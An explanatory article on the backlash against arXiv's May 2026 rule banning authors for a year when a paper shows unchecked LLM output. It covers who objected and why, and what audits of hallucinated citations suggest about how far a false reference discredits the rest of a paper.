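# The backlash against arXiv's May 2026 rule on authors' responsibility for AI errors

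## What arXiv announced in May 2026

arXiv is a free online archive of preprints, research papers that their authors post publicly before peer review (the scrutiny by other experts that journals and conferences require). On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a new penalty. arXiv would ban authors for a year if a paper of theirs contained clear proof that nobody had checked the text an AI system had produced for it. Many researchers approved. Others objected that the rule would hit co-authors who could not have caught the fault, or that a year was too much for one slip. Press accounts differed on what the rule covered and on how new it was, so its wording needs some care.

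### arXiv and its moderators

arXiv has existed for more than three decades. Cornell University hosted it for over 20 years, and by 2026 it was becoming an independent nonprofit, according to The Next Web (2026). In January 2026 it held nearly 3 million manuscripts, by the count of Library Learning Space (2026), most of them in computing, physics and mathematics. Physicists and mathematicians have long used it as their main way of circulating work before peer review.

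Machine learning depends on arXiv even more heavily. Researchers in that field read, cite and build on new papers long before any journal or conference accepts them, and some of the papers are never formally published. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv is arguably taking over the role of journals and conferences in computer science and AI, so that having a complete paper on the server can itself confer status. A researcher whom arXiv shuts out can still publish elsewhere, but colleagues will probably take longer to see the work.

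arXiv does not peer-review what it posts. It relies on moderators, volunteers who hold the highest degree in their field and who look at each submission, usually before it goes public. They check that a paper belongs in its category, that it is of scholarly interest and that it meets basic standards of preparation, references included. They can decline a paper, but they do not give its authors feedback.

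The load on these volunteers has grown quickly. Times Higher Education reported that monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, about twice the 2020 figure. arXiv had begun to tighten its rules before Dietterich's announcement. Since October 2025 its computer science section has accepted position papers (the academic equivalent of opinion pieces) and surveys of existing research only after they have passed peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), a post on arXiv's blog. From 21 January 2026 first-time submitters also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.

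### What unchecked AI text looks like

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It generates text from patterns learned in training and does not look anything up unless it is connected to a search tool. When a user asks for a citation, it may produce a hallucinated reference, which is a citation to a work that does not exist. The citation may be correctly formatted and name real authors and a real journal.

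Giving the wrong year for a real article is a different and much more ordinary error than citing a work that does not exist. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, traces many such errors to faulty catalogue data, such as when Google Scholar merges two versions of a work. He reads arXiv's rule as aimed mainly at citations of nonexistent works.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), which arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, co-wrote, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers on arXiv and three other repositories. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone was 146,932 hallucinated citations. The study is dated 8 May 2026, six days before Dietterich's announcement, and Richardson thought the policy "undoubtedly follows" from it. Dietterich did not mention the study when he announced the penalty.

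Another sign of unchecked text is the meta-comment, a remark from the chatbot to its user that was left in the paper when someone pasted in the whole reply. A typical example is an offer to make further changes. Anyone who reads the page will notice it, whereas detecting a hallucinated reference requires searching a database.

### Dietterich's thread

Dietterich (2026) set out the rule in five short posts on X. He began with what can be called the responsibility clause, under which anyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for everything in it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The clause binds each author separately and equally, whether they wrote a passage, uploaded the file or contributed one measurement.

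In the second post he listed what authors are responsible for when a paper contains an AI tool's output: inappropriate or biased language, plagiarism, mistakes, incorrect references and misleading content.

Dietterich's third post covered penalties, which he said arXiv had "recently clarified". They apply only where a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the LLM generated. Given such evidence, he wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". He did not spell out his reasoning, but it was presumably that a leftover chatbot remark shows nobody read that passage with care, so a reader has no assurance that the authors read the others. He presumably also had in mind that arXiv does not review papers in depth, so readers depend mostly on the authors' own care.

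The fourth post gave the penalty, a one-year ban from arXiv. After the ban, arXiv will post an author's paper only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Dietterich set no end date for this requirement, though arXiv's scientific director later said that it applies only in some cases and typically lapses after three papers. The Next Web wrote that a journal would have to accept the work, but Dietterich wrote "venue", which could include conferences, a large difference in computer science.

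He closed with examples of incontrovertible evidence, which were hallucinated references and two meta-comments. One comment was an offer to revise a 200-word summary. The other was a note that the data in a table were illustrative and that the author still had to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. The thread attaches the same penalty to both, although the second is more serious. The offer to revise a summary is embarrassing but does not affect the results, while the note about the table means that the paper presents figures nobody measured.

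Some of the coverage confused what authors are responsible for with what gets them banned. Times Higher Education combined the second and third posts and reported that authors would be banned for incontrovertible evidence of any fault on the long list, including errors and biased content. Under Dietterich's wording, authors are responsible for a subtle mistake in an LLM-written proof, but the mistake alone would not get them banned, because people who check their work carefully also miss things. 404 Media, which reported the thread within a day, wrote that arXiv would ban people for submitting "obviously AI-generated work". That is also too broad, because authors can carefully check text that is still recognisably a chatbot's.

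Researchers may still use an LLM to draft, edit or analyse, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East noted in its account of the rule. arXiv's standing policy asks authors to report any significant use of such tools, in keeping with the norms of their subject, and bars them from naming a chatbot as an author. The penalty, as Dietterich described it, would not apply to someone who had an LLM write an entire first draft, disclosed it and then verified every line and reference.

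### An old duty with a new penalty

arXiv had published the responsibility clause more than three years earlier, on 31 January 2023. ChatGPT had been released two months before that, and researchers were asking whether a chatbot could be an author of a paper. arXiv's leaders and advisers said no, partly because a computer program cannot take responsibility for what a paper contains. UKSG (2023), an association of libraries and publishers, reprinted the policy in full. In the policy's second point, arXiv reminds authors that by signing a paper they "each individually take full responsibility for all its contents". The list of faults that follows is nearly word for word the one in Dietterich's second post, except that "biased content" was added later.

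This origin helps explain why the clause is so broad. arXiv had ruled that software could not be held responsible for a paper, so it had to say who would be, and it chose every named author.

Dietterich attributed the clause on full responsibility to arXiv's Code of Conduct, but the Code, as it stood in December 2025, does not contain it. The clause is in the moderation policy's passage on generative AI tools. The Code requires members of the arXiv community to represent their work honestly, be accountable for their own decisions and follow arXiv's policies, and a breach may bring a warning or a suspension. The misattribution matters little to whether arXiv may suspend authors, since the Code obliges them to follow the other policies. It matters more to what authors could have known. A co-author who consulted the Code that winter would have found a duty to be accountable for their own decisions,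 which is much narrower than responsibility for every line a colleague pasted in.

The 2023 policy named no penalty. The Code already allowed suspension, and since autumn 2025 the computer science section had required surveys and position papers to be peer reviewed first. In May 2026 arXiv combined suspension and prior peer review into a standard penalty for a specified fault and publicly announced it. The Next Web called this the first formal penalty from a major preprint platform for AI-generated slop. TechSpot wrongly called it a "new code of conduct". CERN Courier (2026), a magazine for particle physicists, described the change as enforcement rather than a new rule, which fits Dietterich's own talk of clarified penalties. That description is accurate about authors' duties, but it understates what changed for an author who makes a mistake, because nobody had previously published a fixed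 term of exclusion for a first offence.

### Who decides, and who confirmed it

None of the five posts explained who would judge a case, but later coverage described the procedure. A moderator flags the evidence, the chair of the relevant section has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the ban, and the author may appeal. A single violation is enough for a ban. In computer science, the chair is Dietterich. A case can start from arXiv's own screening or, once a paper is public, from a reader's complaint under the Code of Conduct.

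The section chair has a larger role here than in everyday moderation, where chairs mostly review procedure and seldom overrule a moderator's judgment of content. The timing of the appeal is less clear. TechSpot reported that authors could appeal before a ban became final, while Times Higher Education called the ban immediate. arXiv's moderation policy doesn't settle this because it covers only appeals about declined papers and the classification of posted ones.

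At first, the only public source for the rule was a thread on X by Dietterich, a section chair at arXiv. The opening post had more than 600,000 views while replies were still coming in, and readers could reasonably wonder whether he was speaking for computer science or for all of arXiv. Tay noted that the rule had not appeared on a formal arXiv page, but he advised researchers to treat it as real because Dietterich had also described it in an interview with *Nature*.

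The answer was clearer by 23 July, by which time Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, had confirmed the suspension to CERN Courier. His remit is not limited to computer science. He gave the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Dietterich's wording had referred to something the authors failed to do, whereas Sigurðsson's refers only to where the text came from. For made-up references, the two thresholds will usually cover the same papers. Sigurðsson also said that arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they agreed to be listed, and that it would not suspend the whole author list of a very large collaboration.

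arXiv has since revised its moderation policy, which now includes a cap of two new papers a month per author. The responsibility clause is still there, and the policy does not mention the one-year ban.

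## Who objected and what they asked for

Within about a week of Dietterich's thread, the people objecting to it had a reputation for wanting to escape all blame. Wilkins (2026) put this most bluntly in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations*, an article for the technology site Futurism. He described "a vocal minority of academics" who wanted to write original research with AI without being held responsible for any hallucinated claims or data in it. None of the three people he quoted asked for that.

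### The three people Futurism quoted

James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, asked whether arXiv really expected every author to check every citation, even one in a language that only a co-author could read. In a longer interview with Grove the following month (*Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, 2026), Miller compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the limit, which deserves a speeding ticket, and agreed that people should think less of authors who include one.

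One of his remarks comes closer to Wilkins's description. He told Grove that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour, and yet arXiv expects all of them to check every citation or risk a ban. He may have meant that eminent people are above checking, or that they should leave it to a co-author, who would still have to answer for it. The second reading fits his question on X better.

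Luca Ambrogioni, an assistant professor of AI at the Donders Institute, called the rule far too strict. He conceded that leaving a prompt in a paper is sloppy and that false citations are more serious than copy-and-paste slips, but he objected to a punishment he took to be permanent. Wilkins told Futurism's readers about a ban of "up to a year" but left out the requirement that follows it, for papers to be peer-reviewed before they go on arXiv. Without knowing about that requirement, readers would find talk of a lifetime ban hysterical.

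Neal Amin, a former neuroscientist and Stanford clinician who later founded a biotech startup, wrote on X that "this is what overreaction looks like and how gatekeeping starts". The word "overreaction" suggests that he would have accepted a milder reaction, though one sentence on X is weak evidence of his considered view.

arXiv already practiced gatekeeping, or control by a few people over whose research gets a hearing, before May 2026. Its moderators turned papers away, and newcomers needed an endorsement. The rule added a restriction that is awkward for a preprint server, because once an author's ban ends, journals and conferences decide which of that author's papers arXiv will post. A Mastodon user called neuralreckoning, who advocates publishing reform, complained that arXiv had made itself a second-class citizen by deferring to "reputable" venues. Richardson, the research-integrity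 specialist at Northwestern, also saw a difficulty, telling Times Higher Education that arXiv's mission is to share research quickly and freely, and that its assumed role is to host work that has not yet passed the traditional gatekeepers.

The best answer to Amin is that this restriction applies only after a paper's contents show that nobody checked it. It will not affect an unknown researcher with an eccentric theory whose references are real, unless a co-author is careless.

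### Four different demands

The objectors mostly asked for one or more of four things: no responsibility for AI errors, responsibility only for one's own part of a paper, a lighter penalty, or a fairer procedure.

None of the critics quoted by name in the press and blogs asked for authors to bear no responsibility at all, though somebody on X may well have. Eric Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, came closest when he wrote, in a post that Grove quotes, that a referencing mistake is no big deal if the discovery is correct, and that good scholars shouldn't waste their talent on page numbers. Even by his standard, authors must get the discovery right, and a wrong page number was never grounds for a ban. None of the named critics defended made-up data, which Wilkins had included in his charge.

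The most widely supported request was that authors be responsible only for their own part of a paper. Miller's question about languages amounts to the same request. neuralreckoning argued for it with the case of a master's student whose senior colleagues submit a paper without showing the student the final version, after someone's grammar tool has inserted a hallucinated reference. Pierre Colmez, replying to Dietterich, joked that the rule would be a lot of fun in fields where papers have infinitely many authors. Luis Pedro Coelho, in *A few thoughts on #arXivgate*, called equal blame for co-authors the biggest objection, and admitted that critics who pressed it came across as soft on AI slop. Wilkins probably got his impression this way, since readers of a two-line post can easily mistake "I can't answer for my co-author's section" for "nobody should have to answer for it".

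Ambrogioni wanted a lighter penalty, as did Miller, who made the speeding ticket comparison, and Amin implied the same. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, made the case more fully in an article that ScienceAlert republished. He supported some sanction for reckless use of AI but thought arXiv's was drastic. He preferred to have AI systems search for every reference in a paper and pass the suspect ones to a person. He also thought it harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of authors for one member's lapse, which places him among those who wanted each author held responsible only for their own part.

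Some of the people who asked for a fairer procedure liked the rule. Felipe Herrera called it positive for arXiv but wanted listed co-authors to confirm their authorship, to prevent misuse. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich whether he too would be banned if somebody uploaded an AI-generated paper under his name without his knowledge. Others expected arXiv to be more lenient with well-connected researchers. The Decoder, an AI news site, mentioned only these two worries, false listing and selective enforcement, in its summary of the critical replies, while Futurism featured a very different set of objectors.

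arXiv can grant one of the critics' demands and refuse the rest. By July it had largely answered Kontorovich's. Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, had made joint responsibility depend on consent. He told CERN Courier that if someone adds an author without that author's knowledge, arXiv would generally refer the person who did it to their institution. For teams of thousands, arXiv would rely on the collaboration to find and punish the member responsible, though it might suspend that person too. Neither answer helps neuralreckoning's student, who agreed to be an author and works in a small group.

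A few reactions fit none of the four demands. Natalie Khalil, who founded a platform that uses AI to help with peer review, told *Nature* that arXiv was treating a symptom, since a banned researcher would carry on elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this was no reason to let irresponsible work onto arXiv. Others wanted arXiv to go further. Valeri Kremnev, who co-founded an AI startup, supported the rule and asked why it stopped at hallucinations. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who has pointed out suspected hallucinated references in education journals, told Grove that a one-year ban was, if anything, lenient.

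### How many people objected

Wilkins called the objectors a "minority" but gave no figures, and nobody ran a poll. He may have been right, but the evidence consists only of counts from X and the impressions of people who were reading it at the time.

In an early copy of the thread, Dietterich's opening post has what appear to be 4,163 likes, 692 reposts and 86 replies, on about 623,000 views. The post announcing the penalty has 1,645 likes on about 207,000 views. The penalty post has slightly more likes per view (0.8%, compared with 0.7% for the opening post), so the readers who reached it do not seem to have been put off. But it had only a third of the views. Many people who liked the opening post were approving a statement about authors' responsibility, and some may never have seen the penalty.

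The economist Joy Buchanan wrote on the blog Economist Writing Every Day that researchers seemed happy with a one-year ban at first. Some became nervous, she wrote, when she pointed out that the condition that follows the ban is, for a preprint server, essentially a ban for life.

Eleven replies in the same copy of the thread contain text. Five welcome the rule, five complain about it or about arXiv, and one is Kontorovich's question. The most-liked reply in favour, from the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, urged arXiv to enforce the rule strongly and had 219 likes. The most-liked complaint, about selective enforcement, had 140 likes but was seen by more people. Eleven replies are far too few to estimate overall opinion.

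*Nature* reported "a torrent of both positive and negative comments" but did not say which were more common. *The purpose of citations* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says the vast majority of people who replied to Miller and one other critic strenuously objected to what they had written, but this describes only the response to two people's posts. An earlier post on the same blog, *Academia!* (2026), says the row spread because somebody had written something that others could not believe. Posts that spread for that reason mostly attract people who disagree with them.

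None of this shows what share of arXiv's authors opposed the rule. Commenters on X were self-selected, and readers cannot tell from a like whether someone was reacting to the duty to check or the ban on co-authors. Junior co-authors, who neuralreckoning says are most at risk from the rule, also have the most to lose by arguing publicly with a section chair. A reliable count would have helped arXiv judge how much resistance to expect, but it could not have settled whether equal blame is fair.

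### What each side misread

One person replying to Dietterich accused arXiv of quarantining modern language tools. arXiv allows those tools, as Wilkins made clear. Support for the rule did not imply hostility to AI. The technology blogger John Gruber, responding to the news, saw no conflict between being generally pro-AI and being "vehemently anti-slop" (Gruber, 2026).

Critics also took the peer-review-first requirement to be permanent, which was a fair reading of Dietterich's post. But on 22 May the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), which called the rule obviously a good idea, described the requirement as a kind of probation covering an author's next few papers. Sigurðsson confirmed something close to this in July.

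Some of the rule's defenders were defending a stricter rule than the one arXiv had announced. According to *The purpose of citations*, the people answering Miller insisted that of course scholars read their sources. Perhaps they should, but arXiv does not ban anyone for failing to. A team can cite a real paper that none of its members has opened, and the citation will not count as hallucinated. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach holds himself to an even higher standard. He thinks an author's name on a paper means that the author has verified every claim, number and proof in it. A researcher could admire that standard but think it the wrong basis for a ban, and could also fall well short of it without coming close to being banned.

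### Insults and motives

According to Grove, people on X responded to Miller's posts about how severely arXiv should punish an error by calling him a "fraud", "dishonest" and a "pathetic loser" who stood for everything bad about his discipline. One critic suggested reviewing his tenure and promised to complain formally to his employer. A reader who commented under the feature fundamentally disagreed with Miller and considered arXiv's penalties reasonable, but called the insults inexcusable. The insults also make the public record harder to interpret, because a researcher who had seen them would have had a good reason to keep similar doubts private.

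Miller told Grove that his critics use bad citations to discredit AI because academics are "terrified" of being outperformed and then replaced by it. He expected hallucinated references to disappear within a few years, or even months. On the other side, Wilkins's article implied that the rule's critics wanted credit for work they had not done or checked. *Academia!* called economists "the hit dogs that howled loudest", suggesting that they complained because they were guilty, and linked some of the complaints to a wish to be cited as often as possible.

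Neither theory fits the people involved very well. Dietterich has spent his career in machine learning. Kremnev, who runs an AI startup, and Beyer, who builds AI systems, both supported the rule, so fear of the technology is unlikely to explain their support. Among the critics, neuralreckoning shares the anger at AI companies and at people who generate whole papers. Coelho says that he does not publish much, and believes that scientific fraud should sometimes lead to prison. Sigurðsson explained arXiv's motive in a response to what he called the "flap", which Economist Writing Every Day reproduces. He wrote that the extra consequences were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from repeatedly making egregious submissions.

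People's motives don't determine whether their arguments are right. Even if Miller's opponents are afraid for their jobs, that doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to expect an economist to check a co-author's references. Motive matters more when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Miller says that economics papers pass back and forth between many co-authors and pick up errors along the way, and a reader might discount this as coming from someone with a stake in leniency. But the drafts of such papers, and their references, can be checked without trusting Miller.

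## What a made-up reference shows about the rest of a paper

Miller and his critics argued mostly about how bad a hallucinated reference is, but the justification for arXiv's penalty depends more on how much a reader can infer from it about the rest of the paper. Dietterich said that if a submission contains clear proof of unchecked LLM output, arXiv can't trust anything else in it. By that reasoning, one false reference in a list of sixty discredits a paper even if nobody has found fault with its results. If he is wrong, arXiv can still punish carelessness, but it needs a different reason.

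### Four faults

Part of the quarrel came from people talking about different faults. Four need separating, and only two of them can lead to a ban.

The mildest error is a wrong detail in a reference to a real work. Sixteen papers at leading AI conferences cite a well-known 2020 paper, AugMix, under a title it never had. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely source. The citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, returned the wrong title. Anyone who searches for "AugMix" will still find the paper. The responsibility clause covers this sort of mistake, but authors will not be banned for it.

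arXiv's rule was aimed mainly at references to works that do not exist, and it covers them if an LLM produced them. Xu and colleagues found one in a 2025 conference paper, which cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. No such article turned up in any major database. Those names are suspiciously bland, but other made-up references are more convincing. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, reports one credited to several prominent scholars in the field. None of them wrote it, and no paper begins on the cited page.

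A paper can also cite a real work that does not support its claim. Suppose a paper says that a drug is safe for children and cites a real trial that enrolled only adults. A search will find the trial, but only someone who reads it will notice the problem. The rule does not cover such citations, and better tools may not prevent them. Tay, the Singapore librarian, checked 100 references from two AI search tools built for academic literature and found no invented works, but he warned that such tools can still misread the papers they retrieve.

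The last fault is the leftover meta-comment, which the rule covers. Dietterich's thread gives the example of an offer to revise a 200-word summary. Ambrogioni thinks copy-and-paste slips are less serious than false citations, and in a post that Wilkins quoted, he pointed out that a long paper may well have one in its supplement. He is probably right that they do less harm, but a meta-comment is stronger evidence of unchecked LLM output than a false reference, because a faulty database can introduce a false reference but not a meta-comment.

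Some references have more than a wrong detail but are not wholly invented. Early in 2026 Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, learned that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the entry gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) did not lead to the preprint. According to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), one of the dental paper's authors explained that an LLM had suggested the citation and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the citation. Dietterich's examples do not show whether arXiv would ban someone for this. The entry was based on a real work, which is a reason for leniency, but an LLM garbled it and nobody noticed before publication.

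### From a missing work to an unchecked paper

Dietterich's one-sentence argument has several steps. If a cited work does not exist, the authors did not look it up, so they did not check what the LLM gave them. They therefore cannot expect anyone to trust the rest of the paper.

It can be hard to establish that a work does not exist. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 suspicious citations, and 16 research assistants spent about a month searching for the cited works by hand. They found 1,301 of them, a little over half. Another 490 citations were to websites, blogs and the like, and only 739 were wrong or untraceable. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious of about 4,000 publications. In 65 they found at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. They could not decide about 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages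 other than English. arXiv can be much surer about a reference to a paper supposedly on arXiv or in the proceedings of a big conference, because it can check a complete list of the papers.

An author who cites a work that does not exist may still have looked it up. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a nonexistent paper on tricking chatbots, supposedly presented at a leading language-technology conference in 2024. Google Scholar has an entry for it, and more than one later paper cites it. Yin and colleagues found that such entries are becoming more common. An author who searched for the title would have found the entry and might have stopped there. But there was no paper to open, so it is still fair to conclude that nobody read it.

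A made-up reference can also enter a list after authors have checked it properly. In her blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a friend who, rushing to meet a deadline, gave an LLM a complete, correct set of references to reformat. The LLM added a nonexistent paper, with the friend among its authors, and the friend submitted the result. Hullman does not treat this as an excuse, but the friend's team had correct details for every work they meant to cite and failed only to check the final version.

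A false reference does not prove that an author failed to check an LLM's output, because the author may not have used one. Of the 94 researchers whose survey answers Xu and colleagues analysed, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. Someone who copies a false entry from another paper's bibliography has been careless, but not about an LLM's output. Some false references are also older than chatbots. A security paper from 2022 cites "Heimdallr", supposedly from a 2021 conference, but Xu and colleagues did not find it in that conference's full proceedings.

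The word "authors" is the other weak point, because one person on a team of five may have compiled the bibliography with a chatbot while the others checked every proof and measurement. The false reference shows that at least one piece of LLM output went unchecked, but not that the measurements did. Whoever is to blame for the reference, a reader deciding whether to rely on the measurements needs to know if they were checked.

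### How often an LLM is responsible

The largest audit, by Yin and colleagues, covered 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). The arXiv part covered about 1.5 million preprints from January 2020 to August 2025.

Yin and colleagues searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. An LLM then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search matched more of these. Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems or obscure sources. The team treated that older rate as the background and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

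By August 2025 the excess on arXiv had reached 0.39% of references, or roughly 3,353 hallucinated references that month. The team estimated 146,932 for all of 2025 across the four collections, assuming the trend continued to December. They checked only titles, so they would miss a reference that gave a real title the wrong authors or findings, and they consider their total a lower bound.

This method is good for measuring a trend because it shows that there are more missing works than there used to be. It doesn't show which ones an LLM invented, so it is useless for the decision arXiv has to make, which is about one reference in one paper.

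Two smaller audits, in which people checked suspicious references by hand, give some idea of the odds. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security and found at least one invalid citation in 604 (1.07%). That figure includes papers that cited real works under badly wrong titles; 0.86% of all the papers examined cited a work that nobody could trace. The yearly rate of papers with invalid citations averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier rate carried on, it would account for more than half of the papers affected in 2025, and LLMs would account for the rest.

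Sakai and colleagues got a very different result from 17,842 papers at three language-technology conferences. They found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). Even if people alone had caused every case in 2024, that rate would explain only about a ninth of the cases in 2025. The two teams' results probably differ because they checked different kinds of references. Sakai and colleagues concentrated on references that mentioned arXiv or their own field's conferences, where a real paper is easy to find. Xu and colleagues checked every kind, and an obscure but genuine report can easily look made up. A moderator who cannot find a paper that was supposedly on arXiv therefore has good reason to suspect an LLM, but much less reason if the missing item is an old technical report.

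In the first seven weeks of 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference, a figure sometimes mistakenly given as the rate for arXiv. It comes from *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who examined about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that marks an article in the main biomedical index, and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The rate had been about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the precision of their detection system at 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged may not be fabricated. Nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed.

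Topaz and colleagues may have missed many invented references. Yin and colleagues estimate that there were 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. An invented work will often have no PubMed identifier, and Topaz and colleagues left out every reference without one. However, Yin and colleagues' method would also count titles that went unmatched for any new reason other than hallucination. The rate on arXiv is probably higher than one in 277. In Yin and colleagues' data, the share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, or about one paper in 28.

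### The NeurIPS papers

Four months before Dietterich's thread, machine learning researchers had already argued about whether an unchecked reference makes the whole paper untrustworthy. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that it had examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 hallucinated citations across 53 papers in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of the 100 citations. None had caught an author called "Firstname Lastname", or an entry with a note to update its web address. A person in a hurry could have left either of those, so they are weaker evidence of an LLM than a chatbot's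 leftover offer to help.

The NeurIPS board replied in a statement to Fortune (2026) that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". It suggested that an author might have described a real work to an LLM and asked it for a formatted reference. In a message that GPTZero later reproduced, Kyunghyun Cho, an author of one of the flagged papers, thanked the company and wrote that he and a co-author had checked the references and posted an explanation of what had happened.

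Hullman thought the board had missed the point. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so she wanted conferences to treat a made-up reference like a made-up experimental result, whether or not it was accidental. She argued that machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to know that LLMs invent things, so if they still leave no time to check, getting the facts right is not a priority for them. She cared little whether the 53 papers were corrected or retracted, but objected that the board had signalled it would tolerate made-up references in future.

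The comparison with made-up results is fair for some papers. In a review article the references are the data, and the research ethics scholars David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini have proposed treating nonexistent ones as research misconduct if the article's findings rest on them. The comparison does not fit well for a paper that proves a theorem and has one false entry among its background reading. But Hullman's argument applies even if the theorem is correct, because she wrote that it does not matter how likely the main conclusions are to be correct. On her view, a conference could reject the paper for its false reference alone, and arXiv could defend its ban in the same way, without claiming that nothing else in the paper can be trusted.

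### Does one false reference discredit the rest?

David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, agrees with Dietterich. He told Grove that checking references is easy nowadays, and asked how anyone can trust people who don't bother with it to examine their data properly. He would retract papers with made-up references even when the error was unintentional, because readers can no longer trust them. Organisers of the 2026 ACL conference, whose 2024 and 2025 meetings Sakai and colleagues had audited, gave a similar reason for rejecting such papers without review, saying that the integrity of the entire document was compromised.

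Stephen Vainker, the independent researcher who considered a one-year ban lenient, thinks that a false reference usually means an LLM wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise hard to prove because detection software is unreliable. He describes these papers as polished, confident and empty, with a generic call for more research at the end. That may describe the papers he reads in education journals, but it does not fit the case of Hullman's friend, whose LLM was only supposed to tidy the bibliography.

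The objection from Eric Rasmusen, the Indiana economist, is stronger than his remark about page numbers suggests. He also observed that plenty of bad scholars are pedantic. If so, a tidy bibliography is poor evidence of good research, and an untidy one may be poor evidence of bad research. His view is most convincing when readers can check the discovery themselves, as with a proof. With an experiment, they have to trust the authors' account of what happened in the laboratory, and they must judge it mostly by signs of care.

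Computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis explains how a serious researcher might come to neglect references. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (2026), he argues that many citations are perfunctory. Authors add dozens to show that they know the literature, and can now get them from an LLM with almost no effort. He calls the result "cargo cult science", meaning work that looks like science but has little of its substance. He points out that Einstein's 31-page paper on special relativity has no references. Spinellis wants journals and conferences to ask for fewer references, each tied to a particular claim.

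If he is right about how researchers see their reference lists, Sanders's inference is weaker, because someone who skips a task they consider a formality may still be careful with the work they consider their job. But a reader can't tell which tasks the authors took seriously, and the authors did choose to present the list as support for their work. One commenter on Hullman's post asked why authors include references at all if they don't matter.

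Miller made a different argument to Grove, drawing on his days checking citations as a student editor of the *Stanford Law Review*. He said hallucinated references are so obviously wrong that they do no damage to the literature, whereas citing a real source for something it does not say is much worse. The first claim is hard to square with the evidence, because hallucinated references are obvious only to someone who tries to find them. Reviewers at NeurIPS missed all 100 hallucinated references. Yin and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of those references were still there. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on urinary surgery, found by Topaz and colleagues, in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, each tailored to the paper's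 narrow topic and credited to real urologists.

Others agree with him on the second half. Yin and colleagues describe misused real sources as more prevalent and harder to detect, and Hosseini called inaccurate or biased AI-generated citations the bigger problem. But the more harmful fault is not always better evidence of carelessness. Two competent readers can disagree about whether a source supports a claim, and an author who gets it wrong may have read the source carefully, whereas nobody can have read a paper that does not exist. arXiv can therefore reasonably act on made-up references and leave misused sources to reviewers, though it should not claim to be catching the worst offenders.

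The number of false references and their role in the paper also matter. Topaz told Retraction Watch, for *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), that a correction might be more proportionate when one or two false references are incidental to the findings. In his own dataset, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary on Topaz's letter that even one should mean retraction, partly for deterrence, which does not depend on the rest of the paper being wrong.

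### Whether these papers are worse in other ways

None of the four audits tested whether the results in papers with false references are less reliable than those in other papers. Sakai and colleagues say they did not assess quality, and they argue that the papers they identified were accepted for their substantive contributions. A proper test would compare papers that have false references with similar papers that don't, and check the data, code or proofs in both.

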